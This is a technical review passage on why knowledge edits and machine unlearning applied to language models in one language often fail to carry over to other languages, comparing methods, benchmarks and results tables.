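# Cross-lingual transfer failures of machine unlearning and knowledge editing

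## How facts are edited or unlearned, and how models handle several languages

Knowledge editing and machine unlearning both change what a trained language model answers without retraining it from scratch. Editing replaces the model's answer to a factual question, and unlearning removes it. Engineers usually make and check these changes in English. But the model also answers questions in many other languages, and a change that works in the language it was made in (the source language) often has only a weak effect in another (the target language). Cross-lingual transfer is the extent to which the change carries over.

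Suppose a model correctly says that Vladimir Nabokov wrote *Lolita*, and an engineer edits it in English to say that Shakespeare did. *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (2024) uses this change of author to show that one edit can be written in several languages. After the edit, the model answers "Shakespeare" in English. When asked the same question in Hindi, it also answers "Shakespeare" if the edit has reached whatever the two languages share inside the model, and "Nabokov" if it hasn't. Unlearning can be tested the same way. The model refuses or guesses vaguely in English, and the concern is that it still answers "Nabokov" in Hindi.

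In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. With AlphaEdit, the best of their three editing methods on one standard dataset, this happened in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi and 54% in Urdu. An older method, ROME, showed almost no gap between English (51%) and Hindi (50%) on the same data, but only because its edits often failed even in English.

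### A new answer or no answer

An edit starts from a fact written as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) writes the edit as a change from $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$, for example from (*Lolita*, author, Nabokov) to (*Lolita*, author, Shakespeare). A good edit also leaves other facts unchanged and lets the model reason from the new one.

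Unlearning is usually defined in terms of training data. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) splits this data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Training a model that way would achieve this goal but usually takes too much compute, so most methods adjust the existing model to approximate the result.

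An edit targets a fact, such as who wrote *Lolita*, that is the same in every language, whereas a forget set is a collection of particular texts. If the forget set holds only the English texts about *Lolita*, a model trained on everything else would still have learned from the Hindi ones and could legitimately name Nabokov. A Hindi answer that survives unlearning therefore counts as a failure only if the forget set is meant to represent the fact itself, or if the model never saw the fact in any other text. Researchers can guarantee the second condition by inventing the facts.

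Editing and unlearning also differ in what the model should answer afterwards. Editing methods need a replacement answer, as Bronec and Helcl (2026) point out in *Thesis Proposal*, but unlearning requests don't come with one. A common workaround is to supply "I don't know" as the replacement. Bronec and Helcl object that a model must still hold some knowledge of a person to refuse questions about them, and that the refusals may themselves reveal that the person was in the training data. Some experimental evidence also suggests that refusal differs from ignorance. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared unlearned models with a retrained one, using a statistical test whose result is near 1 when the two are hard to tell apart. A method that trains the model to refuse scored below 0.01.

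Editing and unlearning overlap in practice. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods on unlearning tasks. Editing tended to do better on knowledge from pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text), while basic unlearning methods tended to do better on facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). Some methods of both kinds, including ROME, left the model unusable.

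### How editing works

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) sorts editing methods into four families. The simplest is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on text that states the new fact. This often damages unrelated knowledge.

Locate-then-edit methods aim at a few chosen layers. They rely on a picture of the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are processing blocks inside each layer of the model, as a memory of keys and values. When the model reads "*Lolita*", the first half of such a block produces a vector that represents the subject (the key). The second half is a weight matrix that turns this key into another vector (the value), which carries information about the author. To make the edit, an engineer

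- chooses the layers, in ROME's case by an analysis of which internal states matter causally for the model's recall of the fact;
- searches, by gradient descent, for a value vector that makes "Shakespeare" the likely answer;
- calculates a change to the weight matrix so that the key for *Lolita* now yields that value, while other keys keep theirs as nearly as possible.

ROME edits a single fact. MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that existing keys don't use. All three methods calculate the change using only text in the source language. A Hindi question about *Lolita* produces its own key, and the edit affects the answer only to the extent that this key resembles the English one.

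Trained editors use a second network, called a hypernetwork, that learns to turn the gradient from an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more targeted weight change. According to *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), the training should make the edit hold for rephrased questions while leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged. MEND, an editor of this kind, makes the task manageable by breaking the gradients into low-rank pieces, as *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) explains. A translation is in one sense a distant rephrasing, so such an editor could in principle learn to carry edits across languages, but presumably only if its training included examples of this.

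The remaining family leaves the original weights unchanged. SERAC keeps edits in an external memory. If the system judges that a question falls within the scope of a stored edit, a separate small model answers from that edit; otherwise the original model answers. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, and *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes it as needing no gradients or parameter updates. Neither method removes Nabokov from the weights. For a Hindi question, SERAC depends on the system matching the question to an English edit, and IKE depends on the model applying an English sentence in its prompt. We could learn about matching and reading from a failure here, but very little about how the model stores facts.

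### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model against a two-part objective, which Fan and colleagues write as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer and $\theta$ the model's weights. Methods differ in the forget loss $\ell_f$. The retain loss $\ell_r$ keeps the model performing well on the retain set. It is usually the ordinary training loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the retain set gets.

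**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set:

$$\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

Minimising this loss lowers the probability of the old answer. But a logarithm has no lower bound. Cutting the probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by as much as cutting it another hundredfold, so the optimiser keeps changing the model long after the answer has gone. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness quickly dropped to zero and its output turned into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding the retain loss to gradient ascent gives the "gradient difference" method, which Fan and colleagues found damaged the model less but still left it far from a retrained one.

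Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, had already given a more intuitive reason to doubt a reversed loss. They wanted Llama-2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books. Penalising "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" mostly teaches the model to misunderstand "my name is". Where the text names Harry's two best friends, making "Ron" less likely makes "Hermione" more likely. They instead trained the model towards the predictions of a model that had never seen the books. They approximated these predictions partly by replacing about 1,500 expressions specific to the books with neutral ones ("Quidditch" became "Skyball") and recording how the original model continued the altered text. After about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training, the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director.

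Preference objectives take another route. **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** is a standard way to train a model to favour one answer over another. For unlearning, the favoured answer $y_w$ is a form of "I don't know" and the disfavoured answer $y_l$ is the true one:

$$\ell_f = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big).$$

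The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss responds. **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)**, from Zhang and colleagues, drops the favoured answer and keeps only the penalty on the true one:

$$\ell_f = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\Big(1+\Big(\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big).$$

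This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.02, so training almost stops lowering its probability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight no longer shrinks and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

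Fan and colleagues see a flaw in the comparison with the old model. It leads the optimiser to widen the gap on every example, whether or not the answer was hard to dislodge, and since the weight is close to 1 for everything at the start, early training resembles gradient ascent. Their **SimNPO** removes the reference model and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

$$\ell_f = -\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\Big(-\tfrac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \gamma\Big),$$

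with the margin $\gamma$ normally at zero. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, SimNPO scored 0.99 on the test of similarity to a retrained model, against 0.79 for NPO. That benchmark is in English, so the scores are no guide to what happens in Hindi.

**Representation misdirection (RMU)** ignores the output and works on the model's internal states. It grew out of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a project on removing hazardous knowledge. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the full loss, retain term included, as

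$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\|h^{(l)}_\theta(x) - h^{(l)}_{\text{frozen}}(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the model's internal state at layer $l$, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ a fixed scale. Text from the forget set ends up near a meaningless vector, and later layers have nothing sensible to work with. Text from the retain set must keep the state it had in the untouched ("frozen") model. *The WMDP Benchmark* used general Wikipedia text as its retain set, because text too close to the forget set tended to teach the model the hazardous material again. Dang and colleagues also found that RMU works less well in middle and late layers, where the states can be larger than the fixed scale $c$, and proposed a version that adjusts the scale.

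If the forget and retain sets are both in English, these losses include no Hindi text, so they don't directly train the model to forget the Hindi answer or to preserve its Hindi in general. Any effect on Hindi comes from changes to weights that both languages use.

### Why a change might be expected to carry over

A three-stage picture of multilingual models gives reason to expect the side effect to be large. In this picture, early layers process the input, middle layers work with meanings in a form that languages share, and the last layers turn those meanings into words of a particular language. If "Nabokov wrote *Lolita*" is stored in the middle layers, an English edit there should change the Hindi answer too. Verma and colleagues call the assumption behind this reasoning the interlingua hypothesis.

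The original evidence comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), in which Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) through its layers, and a matrix converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The researchers applied that matrix to the vectors from every layer, a technique known as the logit lens. This gives a rough reading of which token the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

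One type of prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. Other prompts had the model repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a sentence. The researchers chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so they could measure the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent at each layer.

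In the largest model, which has 80 layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word appeared to any noticeable degree in layers 1 to 40 during the translation task. The English word dominated from layer 41 to 70, although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word took over only in layers 71 to 80. Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating into English and back. They prefer this reading because most of the middle-layer vector points in directions that have nothing to do with choosing the next word in any language.

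This is good evidence that something shared happens in the middle of the model, but it is much weaker evidence about stored facts. The tasks involve translating, copying and guessing everyday words, and recalling who wrote a novel could well work differently. The logit lens also misses any information in the vector that doesn't bear on the next word. The study covers one model family, with a first check on Mistral-7B that gave the same pattern, and the researchers say they understand little about how the concept space is organised. The shared concept space is therefore a hypothesis here, and any prediction about transfer also assumes that the edit or the unlearning acts on the shared part.

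### What a failed transfer could mean

Suppose the English question now gets the new answer, or none, and the Hindi question still gets Nabokov. At least three explanations fit.

**An edit may fail to transfer because the model stores the fact separately for each language.** The model may have learned about *Lolita* once from English text and again from Hindi text, and the engineer changed only the English copy. This is possible even if the answers matched before the edit. Verma and colleagues cite earlier work by Ifergan and colleagues, who found that a model can answer consistently across languages without shared representations. But a failed edit doesn't prove separate storage, because a locate-then-edit method may write to a different layer from the one where the model keeps the fact, and so miss a fact that the languages share.

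**The change acted only on the output stage.** The fact is still in the shared middle layers, but the step that turns it into English words has been altered. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, report something close to this for unlearning, which left the shared space largely intact and mainly changed later layers. By adding a single correcting direction to the model's internal states, without any retraining, they recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in one model and 90% in another. This is the worst of the explanations for anyone who needs the information gone, because the surviving copy can still be reached through every language whose output step was not altered.

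One way to distinguish these two possibilities is to ask in one language and request the answer in another. If storage is separate for each language, the language of the question should matter most, because it probably determines which copy the model looks up. If only the English output is blocked, an English question should still yield Nabokov when the answer has to be in Hindi. Models may well do some of both.

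**The model could hardly answer in the target language before unlearning.** Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B facts about invented authors in English and scored its answers out of 100 before any unlearning. It reached 93 in English but only 14 in Chinese, 11 in German, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. They then unlearned some of the facts in English. The English score for those facts fell by 90 points and the German score by 7, but this gap exaggerates the failure of transfer because German had only 11 points to lose. The final scores, 3 in English and 4 in German, mislead in the opposite direction. They make the forgetting look equally thorough, when the model already lacked most of the knowledge in German. A fair comparison uses residual access, the share of the original knowledge gain that survives in each language. Where the gain was close to nothing, even that share will be mostly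 noise.

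## Tests that edit a fact in one language and ask in another

The most direct way to measure cross-lingual transfer is to edit a model in one language and question it in another. Researchers usually start from a dataset of English edits and translate its questions and answers. They then make each edit in the source language only and score the model's answers in the target language. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, write the goal for the target language as

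$$p'(x^t) = \begin{cases} I^t(y_e) & \text{if } x^t \in I^t(\mathcal{X}_e) \\ p(x^t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the model before the edit and $p'$ is the model after it. $x^t$ is a question in the target language, $y_e$ is the new answer, $\mathcal{X}_e$ is the set of source-language questions that the edit should affect, and $I^t$ is translation into the target language. So a Hindi question about the author of *Lolita* should get the Hindi form of "Shakespeare", and every other Hindi question should get the same answer as before.

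Most studies use four scores. Suppose an engineer has edited *Lolita*'s author in English and now tests the model in Hindi:

- Reliability is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the edited question itself, here a direct translation of "Who wrote *Lolita*?"
- Generality is the same share for rephrased questions, such as "*Lolita* is the work of which author?"
- Locality is how often the answers to unrelated questions stay the same. "Who wrote *Moby-Dick*?" should still get Melville.
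- Portability is how often the model reasons correctly from the new fact. If someone asks where the author of *Lolita* was born, the answer should now be Stratford-upon-Avon.

Wang and colleagues score reliability only in the source language, so in their study generality is the basic test of transfer.

### English and Chinese

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate ZsRE, a set of short factual questions, into Chinese. Three translators checked the 1,037 test items and corrected about 6% of them. The researchers then applied up to seven editing methods to four open models of about 7 billion parameters, editing in English and testing in Chinese, and the other way round. The table gives their results, as percentages of exact matches, for English edits to Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 with extra training on Chinese.

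| Method | New answer to rephrased English question | New answer to rephrased Chinese question | Same answer to unrelated Chinese question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55 | 3 | 85 |
| MEMIT | 61 | 4 | 94 |
| SERAC | 83 | 3 | 93 |
| IKE | 99 | 78 | 5 |

Edits made with the two locate-then-edit methods, ROME and MEMIT, almost entirely failed to transfer between English and Chinese. The methods did a little better on Baichuan2-7B, the most capable of the four models, where MEMIT's English edits worked on 73% of rephrased English questions and 11% of Chinese ones. On the same model, MEMIT's Chinese edits worked on 89% of rephrased Chinese questions and 1% of English ones.

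SERAC failed just as badly, probably because it didn't match the Chinese question to the stored English edit and so passed it to the original model. That would also explain why it changed so few answers to unrelated Chinese questions.

IKE, which puts the edit in the prompt, is the clearest success. On Baichuan2-7B, its English edits produced the new answer to 96% of rephrased Chinese questions, compared with 70% in English. These models can evidently read a fact in English and use it in Chinese. IKE's drawback is poor locality, meaning that it also changes answers to unrelated questions. Exact matching exaggerates the damage because it counts any change of wording as a change of answer, but IKE also does poorly on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. On Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, its F1 for unrelated Chinese questions was 42, against 98 for MEMIT.

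F1 makes transfer look better than it is in these results. MEMIT scored 11% on Baichuan2-7B but had an F1 of 32, and KN, a method that adjusts individual neurons, had an F1 of 20 even though it never produced the new Chinese answer. The claim that Chinese edits are less reliable than English ones is also questionable. On Baichuan2-7B, ROME's Chinese edits scored 19% on the edited question but 84% on Chinese rephrasings of it, and an edit would not be expected to work better on a rephrasing than on the original. The figures would make sense if the reliability scores for Chinese edits came from the English versions of the questions.

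Real corrections tend to come as running text rather than triples. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested editing from such text with DocTER, a benchmark of invented news articles in English and Chinese, each stating a false fact for the model to adopt. Editing from articles was harder than editing from triples. Even the best in-context method lost about 10 points of editing success, and performance on the cross-lingual tests also dropped. English articles tended to give better results than Chinese ones.

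### Closer and more distant languages

Testing a single language pair reveals little about whether similarity between languages matters. In *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, Beniwal, D and Singh (2024) compared six languages, using smaller models and an easier task. They first trained each model to label statements as supported or refuted. They then edited the model to flip the label of one statement, such as "Donald Trump is the president of the United States", and tested whether a paraphrase in another language also got the new label.

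The table shows how often it did in mBERT, an older Google model that classifies text rather than writing it. The researchers trained the model on English statements, then edited its last four layers with MEND, the hypernetwork method.

| Language of edit | English | French | Spanish | Hindi | Gujarati | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 99 | 99 | 71 | 60 | 64 |
| Hindi | 59 | 76 | 78 | 100 | 90 | 91 |

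Transfer from English to French and Spanish was almost complete. But the task has only two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the 60% for Gujarati may reflect very little transfer. The task also doesn't require the model to produce a name in another language.

Hindi edits carried over well to Gujarati and Bengali, but this may be partly because they changed labels indiscriminately. They changed the labels of 12% of unrelated statements in Gujarati and 13% in Bengali, whereas English edits changed fewer than 2% in French and Spanish.

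Transfer also depended on which layers were edited. English edits to mBERT's middle four layers reached Hindi in 75% of cases, compared with 59% for the first four layers and 71% for the last four. In BLOOM-560M, a small text-generating model, English edits also transferred best to Hindi in the middle layers (66%, against 60% and 58%). These results fit the idea that languages share a concept space in the middle of the model, though the differences are modest.

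In *MLaKE*, Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) found a similar grouping in two generative models, Vicuna-7B and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Edits transferred best among English, German and French. Transfer between Chinese and Japanese was weaker, and transfer from the European languages to either of them was weaker still. Wei and colleagues attribute this pattern to language family and, for Chinese and Japanese, to historical influence.

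Others emphasise writing systems. Beniwal and colleagues divide their languages into a Latin and an Indic group, and *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* (eight languages) concludes that script plays a crucial role. Verma and colleagues cite work by Ifergan and colleagues in which edits transferred better between languages with the same script. But Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali each have their own script, though the three are related, so shared letters can't fully explain Beniwal and colleagues' result. These causes are hard to separate with the languages tested so far, because French, Spanish and German resemble English in script and much of their vocabulary, and models are also trained on a lot of text in all three.

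### How well a direct edit works in the target language

An English edit may fail in Tamil because the model is hard to edit in Tamil, even when the edit itself is made in Tamil. Banerjee, Halder and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Boundaries*, tested for this with two designs. In "each language for itself" (ELFI), they edited and questioned the model in the same language. In "each language for others" (ELFO), they edited it in one language and questioned it in the rest. They took about 550 edits each from ZsRE and CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, and translated them from English into seven languages with Google Translate.

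The table gives reliability on CounterFact, measured as the percentage of outputs that contained the new answer. The European rows are for TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model. The researchers used a separate model for each Indian language: OpenHathi for Hindi, Tamil-LLaMA for Tamil, and Kan-LLaMA for Kannada.

| Language of question | ROME, edit in same language | ROME, edit in English | MEMIT, edit in same language | MEMIT, edit in English |
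|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83 | 48 | 73 | 40 |
| Spanish | 82 | 51 | 70 | 40 |
| French | 83 | 50 | 65 | 45 |
| Italian | 87 | 45 | 74 | 35 |
| Hindi | 2 | 56 | 45 | 2 |
| Tamil | 12 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| Kannada | 21 | 1 | 14 | 0 |

In the European languages, English edits were roughly half to two-thirds as effective as direct edits. With MEMIT, transfer to Tamil clearly failed, as direct edits worked about half the time and English edits almost never did. The Kannada results are less informative because direct edits mostly failed there too. Each Indian language had its own model, so differences between these rows could come from the models rather than the languages. Merging the three models into one didn't close the gaps.

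The Hindi results are strange. ROME's English edits gave the new answer in Hindi 56% of the time, although ROME hardly worked when applied in Hindi. MEMIT showed the reverse. On ZsRE, ROME's English edits gave the new answer to only 3% of Hindi questions. The 56% would be impressive transfer to a distant language, but I would want to see it replicated before relying on it.

The size of the gap also depends on which score is used. On rephrased German questions, ROME reached 27% with direct edits and 25% with English ones, a small gap because direct edits also generalise poorly. Locality scores are even harder to compare between studies. For ROME on ZsRE, Wang and colleagues report exact-match locality of roughly 64% to 96%, while Banerjee and colleagues report 0% to 1%, even when the edit and the question are in the same language. Banerjee and colleagues appear to compare the edited model's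 answer with the correct answer rather than with the model's answer before the edit, which may already have been wrong.

Wei and colleagues also edited and tested in the same language, and the results depended heavily on the model. MEMIT's Chinese edits worked for 4% of Chinese questions in Vicuna and 43% in Qwen. Its English edits worked for 61% of English questions in Vicuna and 75% in Qwen. In general, the better a model answered questions in a language before editing, the better edits in that language worked.

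### Questions that need a further step

Portability is low almost everywhere, including in the source language. Wang and colleagues found that after MEMIT edited Baichuan2-7B in English, the model gave exact answers to only 2% of the reasoning questions in English and 1% in Chinese, so there was almost nothing to transfer. With IKE, it gave exact answers to 38% in English and 42% in Chinese.

*MLaKE* includes 4,072 questions that chain two facts together. One asks which country the institution that employed Carl Sagan is in. If an edit moves Sagan from Cornell University to a university abroad, the model has to recall the new employer and then its country. When MEMIT was used on Qwen and the edits and questions were in the same language, accuracy fell from 75% on single-fact questions to 41% on chained ones in English, from 60% to 20% in German, and from 43% to 28% in Chinese.

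*Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing* tests edits made in one language with questions in another that take several steps to answer. It finds that methods that change the model's weights do poorly, partly because an error in one step carries over into the next. It also tests a method that stores edits outside the model, splits each chained question into simpler ones and looks up the most relevant edit for each. Results on the chained questions depend heavily on the language of the edits.

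### English edits in Llama-3.1-8B

Verma and colleagues' English edits to Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned earlier, provide more recent figures. The table gives their full CounterFact results as efficacy, the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more likely than the old one after the edit.

| Method | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 97 | 90 | 59 | 54 | 58 |
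| ROME | 51 | 73 | 50 | 47 | 34 |
| MEMIT | 5 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Efficacy is a lenient score. If the new answer has a probability of 2% and the old one 1%, the edit counts as a success, although the model will most likely say something else. A case also counts if the new answer was already ahead before the edit. Verma and colleagues therefore also measure how far the edit shifted the balance between the new answer $o^*$ and the old answer $o$:

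$$\Delta = \log\frac{P_{\text{post}}(o^*)}{P_{\text{post}}(o)} - \log\frac{P_{\text{pre}}(o^*)}{P_{\text{pre}}(o)}.$$

For AlphaEdit, the average shift was 7.86 in English, 4.63 in German, 0.29 in Hindi, 0.18 in Urdu and 0.16 in Chinese. These shifts are in log odds, so a typical edit multiplied the odds of the new answer against the old by about 2,600 in English and 100 in German, but only by 1.3 in Hindi and 1.2 in Urdu and Chinese. The 59% efficacy in Hindi therefore makes the transfer look much stronger than it was. Even these figures are fairly favourable to AlphaEdit, because Verma and colleagues chose the layers to edit by their average effect in the four languages other than English. Edits made directly in Hindi weren't strong either, with a shift of 0.82.

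This second measure helps explain why ROME's English edits score higher in German (73%) than in English (51%) on CounterFact. German also scores higher on ZsRE (83% against 76%), even though the average shift there was only 0.37 in German, compared with 0.94 in English. The model probably preferred the old answer less strongly in German to begin with, so a small shift was enough to put the new one ahead. On CounterFact the shift was larger in German than in English (0.38 against 0.24), but both were small.

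The two measures are sometimes inconsistent. On CounterFact, ROME and MEMIT both shifted the average balance in Hindi by only −0.02, yet their efficacy there was 50% and 7% respectively. Verma and colleagues list different layers for MEMIT in different places, which might explain some of this discrepancy. Comparisons between methods are in any case less reliable than comparisons between languages for AlphaEdit, the only method that clearly worked in English on this dataset.

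In a second model, Gemma-3-4B, AlphaEdit's English edits on CounterFact shifted answers by 13.8 in English, 12.6 in German, 8.6 in Hindi, 9.9 in Urdu and 6.1 in Chinese. These shifts suggest very good transfer, but there are reasons to doubt it. Urdu edits shifted English answers by 12.8 but Urdu answers by only 1.9, which is hard to explain if edits spread outwards from their source language. On ZsRE, English edits had no positive effect even in English. The measure compares only two answers, so an edit that damaged the model and made the old answer very unlikely could also produce a large shift.

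### What a wrong answer leaves open

Translation can change what a question means. Banerjee and colleagues give the example "To which language family does the official language of Sastamala belong?" Google's French version, translated back into English, has "family language" instead of "language family." To avoid this, the researchers had GPT-4 turn such questions into sentences for the model to complete, and then translated those sentences. Annotators who checked samples of Beniwal and colleagues' translations judged about 88% to be correct on average. Wei and colleagues avoided direct translation by generating questions from facts that Wikidata lists in all five of their languages. They then asked speakers of each language to review the questions.

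The model may also give the right name in a spelling that the test doesn't accept. Green, Gaschi and colleagues (2025), in *BabelEdits*, criticise existing benchmarks for ignoring alternative names and using faulty translations of names. *MLaKE* does accept alternatives, and most of its English answers have 2 to 13. Spelling can also distort the comparison with direct edits. A German edit trains the model on the exact German string that the test looks for, but after an English edit the model has to produce the German form itself. Some of the gap between the two could therefore come from spelling rather than knowledge.

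Even with perfect questions and answers, a test can show that an edit failed to transfer but not why. Wei and colleagues conclude that models use distinct parameters for different languages, but their results also fit the other explanations above, such as an edit that missed a shared fact. They also count how often the edited model's output is identical to the unedited model's, which helps distinguish old answers from new wrong ones. An unchanged answer suggests that the edit had little effect on that question, but it doesn't show at which layer the effect was lost.

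## Tests that teach invented facts, unlearn them in one language and ask in another

When an edit made in English fails in Hindi, nobody can check how the model learned the Hindi answer, because nobody knows which texts on the subject it was trained on or in which languages. Researchers who study unlearning avoid this problem by teaching a model an invented fact in a language they choose, making it unlearn the fact in that language or another, and then asking about it in several.

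### Invented authors

Much of this work builds on a dataset that Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced in *TOFU* (2024), with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. One of them is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956 and known for French literature. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to forget that article.

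The invented authors appear nowhere else, so the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. The retain-only model also takes little compute to make, because the researchers fine-tune the original model on the remaining authors without repeating its pretraining.

When Maini and colleagues asked GPT-4 for fictitious authors without specifying any details, it put most of the birth years in the 1970s and filled the book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model trained on similar text might guess such details without having learned them. The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books.

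TOFU is in English, but translating it lets researchers choose the language in which a model learns its facts. If a model was trained on text about Al-Kuwaiti only in German and can answer questions about him in English, the knowledge must have transferred between languages inside the model.

### Five languages and two models

Xiang and colleagues translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They chose these languages to separate the effects of script and language family. German shares both with English, Russian shares only the family, Turkish shares only the script, and Chinese shares neither.

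They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the authors in one or more languages. They then unlearned two authors (40 questions) using DPO, with refusals in the unlearning language as the preferred answers and a penalty for changing what the model said about the other authors. They repeated the unlearning with five different choices of authors for Qwen, but ran it only once for Gemma. The margins below are 95% confidence intervals from the Qwen runs.

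To score an answer, they used a multilingual entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. For the model's answer $\hat{y}$ and the correct answer $y$, the score is

$$S = \frac{P_E(\hat{y},y) + P_E(y,\hat{y})}{2}\,\big(1-P_C(\hat{y},y)\big)\big(1-P_N(\hat{y},y)\big),$$

where $P_E$, $P_C$ and $P_N$ are the probabilities that the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers average this over the questions and report it out of 100. A refusal scores close to zero. Human annotators judged 50 answers per language and agreed with the entailment model in 85% of cases in Russian and up to 93% in Chinese. That is good enough for large gaps, but a difference of a few points means little.

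TOFU has been public since January 2024, so Qwen2.5's pretraining data could have included the English version. Xiang and colleagues found no sign of this. Before fine-tuning, both models' answers overlapped with the correct ones about as much as those of the older models Maini and colleagues tested.

### A model that learned the authors in three languages

A Qwen model that learned about the authors in English, Chinese and Russian gives the clearest test of transfer, because it could answer well in all three languages before any unlearning. The table shows how much its score for the unlearned authors changed, with the score before unlearning at the head of each column.

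| Unlearned in | English (97) | Chinese (97) | Russian (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −93 ± 6 | −9 ± 5 | −4 ± 7 |
| Chinese | −10 ± 9 | −87 ± 3 | −2 ± 5 |
| Russian | −9 ± 2 | −5 ± 5 | −63 ± 7 |
| English and Chinese | −97 ± 1 | −92 ± 2 | −16 ± 4 |
| English and Russian | −96 ± 2 | −20 ± 11 | −84 ± 4 |
| Chinese and Russian | −37 ± 11 | −93 ± 3 | −81 ± 3 |

English unlearning worked almost perfectly when tested in English, but the model kept about nine-tenths of its score in Chinese and even more in Russian. As with the Hindi texts about *Lolita*, this counts as a failure only if the aim was to remove what the model knew about the people, and not just the English documents about them. It would surely be a failure for a person exercising a legal right to be forgotten.

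Unlearning in Chinese or Russian alone took about 10 points off the English score, but unlearning in both took off 37. Two languages may target the shared fact better than one, but some of the gain might come from extra training, since a forget set in two languages has twice as many examples and presumably gave the model about twice as much unlearning.

### Models that learned the authors in one language

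Xiang and colleagues also taught Qwen about the authors in a single language and then had it unlearn them in each of the five languages. The next table shows the change measured in the language used for teaching.

| Learned in (score before) | Unlearned in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | −90 ± 3 | −7 ± 9 | −17 ± 7 | −13 ± 6 | −16 ± 13 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 ± 7 | −77 ± 2 | +2 ± 6 | +2 ± 6 | +6 ± 5 |
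| German (90) | −41 ± 8 | −3 ± 3 | −86 ± 2 | −10 ± 2 | −8 ± 9 |
| Russian (95) | −10 ± 3 | −6 ± 3 | −11 ± 3 | −90 ± 7 | −3 ± 1 |
| Turkish (99) | −55 ± 8 | −17 ± 6 | −29 ± 1 | −16 ± 4 | −95 ± 1 |

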